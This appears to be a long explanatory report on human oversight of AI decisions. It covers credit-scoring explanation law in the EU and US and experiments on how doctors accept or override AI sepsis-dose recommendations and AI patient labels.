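A person subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set out what this means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score that showed very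 good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK needed at least her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The agency would also have had to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, and the agency must give an explanation even if its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). If Dun & Bradstreet's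 real assessment differed from the score it disclosed, it also had to explain the difference.

The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful. A language model's plausible account of why Maria might be a poor risk would not qualify if the model had no access to the agency's scoring process. The agency could instead tell her that she owed €4,600 on cards with a combined limit of €5,000, and that with a balance below €1,500 she would have scored 168. Maria could then check the balance, dispute it, or pay it down and apply again.

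An agency could still pick a true counterfactual that hides the influence of gender, but doing so would be hard to reconcile with the duty to make clear which data it used.

Agencies often say that their methods are trade secrets. The Court held that an agency that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore check the explanation against the real method, even if Maria never sees the formula. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

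The right recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies to automated decisions. If officers at Maria's bank really decide for themselves, she may not have that right. A second EU law, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, helps fill this gap. Its rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, cover creditworthiness assessments that merely involve automated processing of personal data. They entitle a consumer to a clear explanation from the lender, a chance to give their view, and a review of the decision.

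### The AI Act's rules and their delay

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case. The lender must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

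An officer who sees only "138, refuse" can disregard the recommendation but can hardly interpret it. The pass mark, the points for each factor and the date of the data would help, but Article 14 does not prescribe these or any other kind of explanation.

Article 86 gives the affected person a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that the lender makes on the basis of the AI's output, so the right still applies when an officer signs the decision. Maria could ask what the officer saw and did after the software recommended refusal. If the officer saw nothing and did nothing, the bank would find it hard to call the decision the officer's. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so for consumer loans it may add little to the Consumer Credit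 Directive.

In December 2026, Maria probably cannot use either article. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. Article 14 will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

It is less clear when Article 86 applies. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only parts of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk have not started to apply, and a transitional rule in the amended Act exempts systems already in use before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 86 therefore seems to have no practical effect on credit scoring before December 2027.

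The exemption could last much longer than the delay. A private bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it could remain exempt from both articles for as long as it uses the system. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

If Maria instead applied to an American bank for $10,000 and was refused, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, would require the bank to notify her, generally within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The notice would have to either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. These requirements apply whether an officer, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

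Under Regulation B, the bank cannot tell Maria only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the bank actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But the bank need not say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that she moved too recently.

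The reasons the bank must give still depend on who decided. If Maria is refused because of her score alone, the reasons must come from the score. If her score is high enough but an officer refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If her score falls in a middle band and an officer refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both. An officer who overrides a recommendation to approve therefore needs a reason that the bank can put in writing.

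The commentary allows several methods of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. With made-up numbers, Maria's comparison looks like this:

| Factor | Maria's points | Average among those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 15 | 45 | −30 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 25 | −15 |
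| Recent applications for credit | 28 | 30 | −2 |
| Payment history | 85 | 60 | +25 |
| Total | 138 | 160 | −22 |

Her notice would list card balances and length of residence as the principal reasons. This is a feature attribution, whereas the CJEU suggested a counterfactual. A lender can calculate the attribution exactly for a simple scorecard, but might have to estimate it for a complex model with a method such as SHAP, in which case the principal reasons could vary with the method.

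The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued two circulars about this problem. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not choose the nearest item from the regulation's sample form if that item is not the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

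The bureau has since withdrawn 67 guidance documents, in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of any circular before relying on it. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B rather than the circulars, and neither the Act nor the regulation makes an exception for models that are hard to explain.

### Reasons for the borrower and reasons for the officer

"Proportion of card balances to credit limits" is an acceptable reason on Maria's notice. But it does little to help the officer decide whether to override, because it would be equally true of an applicant about to default and of one who paid off her cards last week.

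Suppose the officer's screen also shows that the balances are six weeks old and that Maria missed the pass mark by 22 points. The officer asks for a current statement, which shows that she has paid off most of the debt. If that raises her points for card balances from 15 to 45, her total becomes 168, she passes, and the officer has a good reason to override the refusal.

The information that prompted this check would not meet the notice rules if the bank sent it to Maria as its explanation. Regulation B does not accept "your score was 22 points too low" as a reason, and the age of the data is not a reason to refuse anyone. A bank that writes its explanations only to satisfy the notice rules may therefore leave out the information its officers most need.

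The counterfactual about Maria's balance comes closest to serving both readers. It gives a fact each can check and shows how much that fact would have to change. But the officer needs it before the refusal, along with the date of the data.

### Whether the law expects too much of officers

Rules that treat human review as a safeguard assume that the reviewer can correct the AI. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws and bills, and argued that this assumption is mostly false. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require.

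Green thinks such rules can be harmful as well as ineffective. Having a person in charge makes a faulty algorithm seem safe, so a government agency may adopt one it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who accepted the output. Maria's bank could likewise blame her loan officer for relying on old card data, even if the screen never showed how old the data was.

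Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing using the algorithm at all, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively and that it improves their decisions. The agency must then publish this justification and get public review and approval before using the algorithm. Green would not allow an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person in charge.

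Loan officers at several real lenders did correct algorithms when they had useful information or could check the AI's reasons. These results count against the claim that oversight rarely works. They are a weaker objection to Green's demand for evidence about each proposed use, because they are the kind of evidence an institution could present to meet it.

Human review also gives borrowers a way to contest decisions. When Maria contests a refusal, she can bring a new bank statement and point to the wrong figure. Her reviewer then has a much easier task than an officer who must find the few bad recommendations among hundreds. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces its output, so the objection has less force against a later review that the borrower requests.

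Public approval is also harder to arrange for a private lender than for a welfare office. Green notes that much of the analysis extends beyond government, but a bank has no electorate, and publishing every detail of its model could help dishonest applicants. A financial regulator could review the evidence instead.

To produce that evidence, the bank would have to compare its officers' final decisions with what the AI alone would have decided. It would also have to lend to some applicants it would otherwise refuse, perhaps a small random sample, to see whether they repay. This would cost money, but without it the bank cannot know how many good borrowers its officers turn away when they follow the AI's recommendation to refuse. Article 14 requires that officers be able to override the AI but doesn't require proof that their overrides help.

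### Flagging or withholding uncertain recommendations

A lender could make the officers' task easier by directing them to the cases where the AI is least certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. With selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain recommendation and the officer decides alone. With selective friction, the officer sees the recommendation with a yellow flag. The paper analyses both designs under United Kingdom law using hypothetical loans, and does not test either on loan officers.

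They measure uncertainty by entropy. If p is the model's estimated probability of default, then

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 when the estimated risk is 50%. The system flags or withholds the recommendation when entropy exceeds a threshold the lender chooses. With a threshold of 0.9, it does so when the estimated risk is between about 32% and 68%.

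This measure would need adjusting for most lenders. Sargeant and colleagues assume that the model predicts whichever outcome is more likely, so its close calls are near 50%. But if a bank refuses anyone above a 15% risk, its close calls are near 15%. An applicant at 16% has an entropy of only 0.63 and would not be flagged, while every flagged applicant would be far over the limit. Such a bank should flag cases near its own limit. It should also flag cases where the model has little data, because entropy is the same for a well-founded estimate of 50% and a guess of 50%.

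Concentrating on uncertain cases makes sense because, if the AI is right only 60% of the time in them, the ratio officers need to break even falls to 1.5.

Withholding the recommendation also assumes that officers do better in these cases without the AI. If an officer working alone would be right 55% of the time, hiding a recommendation that is right 60% of the time makes decisions worse. Even a weak recommendation contains some information, but withholding it prevents officers from deferring to it despite the flag, as some may do if they see it.

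Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about cases where the AI recommends approval but flags the recommendation as uncertain, and the officer refuses. The officer may have information the model lacks, but may also be prejudiced or count the flag itself against the applicant. Overriding an uncertain recommendation to refuse could help people whose records are too thin for the model to assess well.

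Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such helpful overrides are common. They cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. But that study examined judges' bail decisions. Its results are a warning about discretion in general, and the evidence from lenders is more mixed.

#### Discrimination through uncertainty

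Both designs can affect some groups more than others, because models tend to be less certain about people under-represented in the data. Suppose a model is uncertain about 10% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants. If the bank withholds uncertain recommendations, Black applicants are two and a half times as likely to face a manual review, which is slower and whose result depends more on which officer they get.

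Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues accept that reducing errors is a legitimate aim. But a bank that withholds recommendations would have to show why it could not achieve this aim with less harmful measures, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, or flagging. They consider flagging easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the officer keeps the information. Flagging could still be unlawful if it led officers to refuse more applicants from a protected group without sufficient justification.

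Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, lenders may generally make fully automated decisions if they provide safeguards, including information about the decision and a way to contest it. These safeguards do not apply if there is "meaningful human involvement", which gives lenders an incentive to add an officer and a yellow flag, even if the officer almost always agrees with the AI. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the CJEU looked at how strongly lenders relied on the score in practice.

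Sargeant and colleagues recommend that lenders record the model's uncertainty, whether the system intervened, and whether and why the officer agreed. To make perfunctory review harder, officers would have to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding it. Lenders could also use these records to check whether yellow flags lead officers to override more often for some groups than for others, which nobody has yet established.

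## Intensive-care doctors choosing doses for sepsis

A doctor who chooses a dose for a patient with sepsis may never find out whether a different dose would have worked better, whereas a lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid. Researchers who test AI advice on these doses therefore have no known correct dose to compare it with, which makes it harder to say whether a doctor was right to refuse the advice.

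In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls so low that the organs get too little blood. Doctors can raise it by giving fluids into a vein or vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that tighten the blood vessels. Excess fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. The usual guideline is to start with about 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight and add a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, but doctors can adapt this to the patient. Nobody knows how much fluid to give or how early to start vasopressors, and heart failure or kidney injury can limit the use of both.

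### How an AI learns to recommend a dose

The best-known AI system for choosing sepsis doses is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) report in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston. The program splits each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorts the blocks into 750 groups, called states, with similar vital signs and test results.

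In each state the AI can choose among 25 actions, made up of five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor. It gives each action a value between −100 and 100, where a higher value means that patients are more likely to survive. In simplified form:

value of a dose = sum over possible next states of (chance of moving to that state after the dose × value of that state)

In an invented example, doctors gave extra fluid to 200 patients who were in the same state. Four hours later, 150 of them had moved to a state worth 80 and 50 to a state worth 40, so extra fluid is worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70. Doctors gave another 100 patients in the same starting state a vasopressor instead, and 90 moved to the better state and 10 to the worse one, so the vasopressor is worth 76. The AI therefore recommends the vasopressor for every new patient in that starting state.

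The six-point difference may reflect how ill the patients were rather than the drugs they received. If doctors tended to give extra fluid to patients who looked especially ill, and how ill they looked wasn't recorded, those patients would have done worse on any treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that these systems are built on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which is rarely true.

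Testing the AI on old records doesn't remove this problem. Nobody can see how past patients would have fared on the AI's doses, so researchers give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them much as the AI would have. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reports that patients were less likely to survive when their doctor's decision differed from the AI's. On average, those doctors had given more fluid and less vasopressor than the AI recommended. The AI's doses may be better, or doctors' doses may have differed most often for patients who were already in more danger. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics found that early systems recommended nonsensical treatments and undertreated the sickest patients.

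Doctors therefore have good reason to question such a recommendation, but they cannot dismiss it just for being unusual, because an AI that only recommended what doctors already do could not improve on their decisions.

### Thirty-eight doctors in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors would refuse dangerous doses recommended by an AI. They built a simulated intensive-care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a large screen for the AI's advice. A researcher played the bedside nurse. The 38 doctors ranged from juniors to consultants, and each saw six patients, which gave 228 trials.

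In each trial, the doctor examined the patient and chose an hourly dose of fluid and of noradrenaline. The doctor also rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. The doctor then saw the AI's recommendation and chose the doses again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The answer shows whether the doctor considers the dose dangerous or just wouldn't have chosen it.

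Festor and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor saw six, of which four were safe and two were unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system. The researchers also told doctors that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on current patients.

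Four explanations appeared around the recommendation:

| Explanation | What it told the doctor |
|---|---|
| Difference in value | In words, whether the recommended dose was much better than the alternatives or only slightly better |
| Predicted mortality | How the AI expected the change of dose to affect the risk of death in the short term |
| Feature attribution | The five inputs that contributed most to the recommendation |
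| Similar cases | The three past patients who had most influenced the AI's training |

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including doctors who would have let the dose run but asked for a senior opinion raises the unsafe figure to 92%, since a senior colleague would probably have stopped it. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), but the two groups stopped similar shares of the unsafe doses.

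The 92% and the 29% are not directly comparable, because only the 92% includes requests for a senior opinion. Doctors also asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations. They therefore stopped the dose or asked for a senior opinion in between 36% and 65% of these cases, depending on how often they did both.

The nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about one of the two unsafe recommendations. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept their decision. The other two, both junior, had wanted to stop the unsafe dose but agreed to let it continue.

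A doctor who stops an unsafe dose may still drift towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a standard formula:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, the AI recommends 0.50, and the doctor settles on 0.18. The doctor has moved 0.08 of the 0.40 between the first dose and the recommendation, so the influence is 0.2. If the AI had recommended 0.15, the same influence would have moved the dose by only 0.01. In the experiment, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.01 after safe ones and 0.08 after unsafe ones. In at least one of the scenarios, the shift towards the unsafe dose disappeared when the researchers left out doctors who had asked for senior help, so some of the doctors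 most affected seem to have known they were unsure.

### What the stop rates imply

Doctors accepted 71% of safe recommendations and overrode 83% of unsafe ones, so they were about 2.9 times as likely to override an unsafe recommendation as a safe one. Here, safe recommendations count as right in the accuracy formula from the start of this report, and unsafe ones count as wrong. The table applies the 71% and 83% rates to the experiment's mix of recommendations and to an AI that makes unsafe recommendations only one time in twenty.

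| Share of recommendations that are unsafe | Right decisions if doctors accept everything | Right decisions at the observed rates | Ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 66.7% | 75% | 2 |
| One in twenty | 95% | 71.6% | 19 |

In the experiment, the doctors' judgement improved on the AI's recommendations by about eight points. If doctors behaved the same way with the safer AI, their decisions would be 23 points worse than its recommendations, because out of every 1,000 doses they would stop about 276 of the 950 safe ones as well as about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones.

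This makes the doctors look worse than they probably were, because stopping a safe dose isn't necessarily an error. Several doses can be reasonable for the same patient, and the doctors often disagreed widely before seeing any advice. A doctor who stops a safe dose usually replaces it with another safe one, and the patient may lose nothing. But letting an extreme overdose run could kill the patient. If that is more than about 6.6 times as bad as stopping a safe dose unnecessarily, the doctors' stops are worthwhile even with the safer AI (19 / 6.6 is about 2.9).

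If the AI's unusual doses save lives, a doctor who stops a good but unfamiliar dose denies the patient the improvement the hospital bought the system to provide. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the AI's advice is better on average but occasionally harmful, and the doctor can't tell which recommendations are harmful.

The 83% may also be higher than it would be in ordinary use. Extreme doses are easy to spot, and doctors might miss more of the subtler errors that real systems make. The doctors in the study also had no other patients waiting, and a third of their cases included an unsafe dose, which would have kept them alert. But the figure could also be too low, because the "unsafe" label rests on expert opinion. When the researchers tested the cases on colleagues beforehand, agreement with the labels was 93%, so doctors could disagree about even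 extreme doses.

### Where the doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether doctors studied the explanations more closely when the doses were unsafe, as one might expect if the explanations had helped them catch those doses. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, for the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses had worked properly.

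Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice to work out what was wrong with it.

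The doctors probably didn't need an explanation to notice an extreme recommendation, because they could compare it with the dose they had just chosen after examining the patient. If so, making their own decision first protected the patient. It might protect less against a smaller error, which would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

The result is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a modest difference. More importantly, each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so they could not have revealed a fault in the AI's reasoning specific to the unsafe one, and doctors lost nothing by ignoring them. The experiment shows that doctors can reject extreme doses without help from explanations, but not whether they would use an explanation that exposed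 an error.

Doctors nonetheless rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their ratings of each kind of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

Explanations can also draw attention away from what a person is supposed to check. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, explanations as short as "reduction of overstaffing" lowered the median share of time that the 16 hospital staff spent looking at the shift plan from 71% to 64%. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But a phrase like that gives no evidence that the ward is overstaffed, so the staff may have checked less even though the need to check had not fallen.

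The design of the explanation may matter. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for chest X-rays. An explanation of an X-ray can show the reader where on the image the evidence should be, while a prediction that a dose will lower the risk of death does not direct the doctor to anything in the room to check.

### Earlier experiments with the AI Clinician

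Two earlier experiments used the AI Clinician's real recommendations. In the 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive-care doctors reviewed patients' medical data on a computer and prescribed fluid and vasopressor. For some patients, they also saw either the doses that past doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with a feature attribution.

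| What doctors saw besides the patient's data | Average difference in fluid from doctors who saw only the data |
|---|---|
| Past doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour (not significant) |
| AI's recommendation | 90 ml per hour |
| AI's recommendation with feature attribution | 85 ml per hour |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation did not increase its effect. The same was true of vasopressor doses. Because the right doses were not known, the experiment could measure how much the advice changed doctors' decisions but not whether it improved them.

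The feature attribution also didn't explain why a particular dose was best for a group of patients, which is what a doctor would ask. It listed the five measurements that made the patient most typical of their state, which explains only why the AI put the patient in that group. By this account, some doctors were right when they commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense as reasons for a dose.

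Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, had 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud while treating four patients from real records. The researchers chose moments when the AI disagreed with what most past doctors had done. Clinicians saw no AI for the first patient, a plain recommendation for the second, a feature attribution for the third, and for the fourth a chart that ranked five possible treatments by value and showed how often past doctors had chosen each.

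Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever version of its advice they saw, compared with 33% when they saw none. They found the AI more useful when its advice came with a feature attribution, but were no more likely to follow it.

Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, and two followed at least part of every recommendation. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The largest group, twelve clinicians, accepted some parts of a recommendation and changed or delayed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One would accept the fluid but refuse the vasopressor. Another would agree with both but give the fluid first, and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if blood pressure had not risen. Others agreed with the choice of treatment but rejected the amount. One clinician compared the AI's 75 millilitres over four hours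 to "sprinkling water" on the patient.

Negotiation doesn't fit the four outcomes of accepting and overriding. If the AI is right about the fluid and wrong about the vasopressor, a doctor who accepts only the fluid has judged both correctly, yet the decision would be recorded as an override if only full agreement counts as acceptance. To learn whether overrides help, a hospital would have to record each drug separately, with its amount and time.

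Negotiating can also produce a treatment whose value the doctor doesn't know. The AI estimates a value for each combination of fluid and vasopressor, so a high value for a pair doesn't mean that the fluid alone is a good choice. The fluid alone is another of the 25 actions, and the AI can estimate its value if enough past doctors chose it. Showing the doctor that value would make clear what the change gives up, by the AI's estimate. The AI has no value for "fluid now, vasopressor in two hours if needed", because it treats each four-hour block as a single step.

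Eleven clinicians said they would next examine the patient to get information that a chart couldn't give them, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether the heart would respond to more fluid. One said a bedside test would provide one or two pieces of data that were better than what the algorithm had. Like a loan officer's interview, such a test is a good reason to overrule the AI if it produces information the AI didn't have.

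### Progress towards real patients

The developers of the AI Clinician have moved slowly towards using it in hospitals. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, they planned to run it first in "shadow mode" at two British hospital trusts, without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, describes the next stage, in which senior doctors in four intensive-care units would see the system's advice at the bedside. That study, listed as not yet recruiting, would mainly test whether the system works reliably and what doctors think of its advice. A randomised trial of whether patients do better would come later.

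The 2026 review found no prospective randomised trials of such systems. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues write that hospitals have not adopted any AI system that recommends sepsis treatments. Clinical Trials Arena reports a trial in which a language model gave feedback to 66 emergency physicians in San Diego, but the trial measured how well they complied with standards for sepsis care and did not test recommended doses.

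### An explanation that a doctor could test

A recommended dose depends on claims about the patient, some of which a doctor can check. Suppose a doctor plans to give a large amount of fluid and no vasopressor, but the AI recommends very little fluid and a moderate dose of the vasopressor noradrenaline. The table lists what the screen could show.

| What the explanation contains | What the doctor can do | What would count against the recommendation |
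|---|---|---|
| The main measurements behind it, with the time of each | Compare them with the monitor and the patient | The blood pressure reading is three hours old and the pressure has since recovered |
| The reason for preferring the vasopressor: more fluid is unlikely to make the heart pump more | Raise the patient's legs, which sends blood to the heart much as extra fluid would, and watch with ultrasound | The heart pumps much more |
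| The AI's value for its own dose and for the doctor's plan, with the uncertainty and number of past patients for each | See whether the difference is large and well supported | The values are 76 and 72, and the 76 rests on nine patients |
| What should happen next, and by when | Give the dose and check again | Blood pressure has not risen within the hour |

The last row fits the way doctors already work. Several clinicians in the 2023 interviews were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours, and preferred to give a dose and see how the patient responded. Doctors can check a predicted rise in blood pressure within the hour, in time to change the treatment, but they can't check a predicted fall in the risk of death from 24% to 21% in one patient, even afterwards.

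The second row would be the hardest to fill in honestly. The AI Clinician learns which doses went with survival in each group of patients, but does not predict how an individual patient's heart will respond to fluid. A language model could supply a plausible physiological reason, and the doctor would still learn something useful from the leg raise, but the explanation would not reflect how the AI Clinician chose the dose. Developers would do better to add a model that predicts the response to fluid directly. The 2026 review describes one by Bataille and colleagues, which used ultrasound measurements from 100 patients and predicted the response about as well as a leg raise did.

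Showing alternatives also carries a risk, because merely naming a treatment can influence a doctor. In the 2026 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, 25 physicians chose treatments for complex sepsis cases with different kinds of AI information. For one patient, every AI screen mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these screens, 12 considered giving diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. The influence may have been good for the patient, but it occurred regardless of what information the screen gave about the drugs. A list of alternatives should therefore include the doctor's own plan and leave out options with little evidence behind them.

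Doctors also don't have time to test every recommendation. If the AI's dose is close to the doctor's own, a test is unlikely to change much. The system could have doctors enter their own dose first, as Festor and colleagues did, and show the full explanation only when the two doses differ enough to matter.

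## Doctors tested with correct and incorrect AI advice

The intensive-care doctors could recognise an extreme dose immediately, but when wrong advice is plausible, a doctor may discover the error only by noticing how patients fare. In two online experiments, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026, *Doctors vs. Algorithms*) tested whether doctors would notice such an error. They told doctors that an AI had sorted patients into those highly sensitive to a new drug and those less sensitive. The patients were imaginary and the labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

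### Sixty patients with wrong labels

The first experiment included 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience. Each saw 60 patients with an invented disease, one at a time, and knew nothing about them except the AI's label. The AI gave half of the patients one label and half the other. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned at once whether the patient had recovered. For both labels, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

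Doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "less sensitive" ones. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between 70% and 20%, but their ratings averaged 70 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the less sensitive group.

Following the label made the evidence against it harder for doctors to see. The table shows how many recoveries the average doctor would have seen at these treatment rates.

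| | Highly sensitive (30 patients) | Less sensitive (30 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Recoveries with the drug | 18.8 (70%) | 11.7 (70%) |
| Recoveries without the drug | 0.6 (20%) | 2.7 (20%) |
| All recoveries | 19.4 (65%) | 14.4 (48%) |

A doctor who remembers only how often each group recovered will conclude that the label was right. But the recovery rates differ only because the doctor treated one group more often than the other. To see this, the doctor has to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate. In the "less sensitive" group, about seven fewer patients out of 30 recovered than if the doctor had treated everyone.

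The doctors also left only about three patients untreated in the highly sensitive group, so they had little to compare the drug with. Their average rating of 70 for that group matches the recovery rate with the drug, so many may have forgotten that some patients would have recovered without it.

In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. Doctors treated 78% of the highly sensitive patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

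This result is harder to excuse because both groups now recovered equally often overall, so even a crude comparison of recoveries by label would have exposed the AI's mistake. The average doctor left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. But the doctor would also have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and recover, compared with eight in the other group. People tend to judge a treatment by how often it coincides with recovery, and the label had doubled the number of times the two coincided.

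In the first experiment, doctors who liked AI in general, or who rated this AI as reliable, did not follow the labels significantly more often than other doctors. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern of errors in lay people.

The doctors had some reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds not to. In a real clinic they would also have the patient's history, but they would seldom see 60 clear outcomes in a row, each within seconds of the decision. Deference explains whom the doctors treated, but not why they rated a useless drug as fairly effective after seeing the results.

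### What an explanation of the labels could have shown

The AI did not explain its labels, but a feature attribution would probably not have helped. If the screen had listed a patient's age and enzyme levels as the reasons for labeling them less sensitive, the label would have looked better founded, but the doctor would still have had nothing to compare with the outcomes.

A more useful explanation would have given the recovery rate expected for each label. Suppose the AI had predicted that 80% of highly sensitive patients and 40% of less sensitive ones would recover with the drug. The average doctor treated about 17 less sensitive patients, of whom about 12 recovered. If the true rate were 40%, about seven should have recovered, and the chance of 12 or more would be about 1%. A doctor who had this count would have had good reason to doubt the label before the session ended. Software could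 keep the count and show it beside the prediction.

The explanation would also need to include a predicted recovery rate without the drug. In the second experiment, a statement that 20% of untreated patients recover would soon have looked wrong, because 70% did. It would also help to know how many past patients the label was based on and whether they resembled the present ones.

A single doctor may treat too few patients with a given disease to test such predictions, and can't withhold a promising drug just to see what happens, so the hospital would have to pool results from many doctors or run a trial. If an explanation includes explicit predictions, the hospital at least knows what to count.

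### Older experiments in which wrong advice came with explanations

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) did supply explanations, with discouraging results. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, they asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician decided five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation, which was right in eight cases and wrong in four. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and presented each as the work of a different model, so that clinicians could not learn how reliable the AI was.

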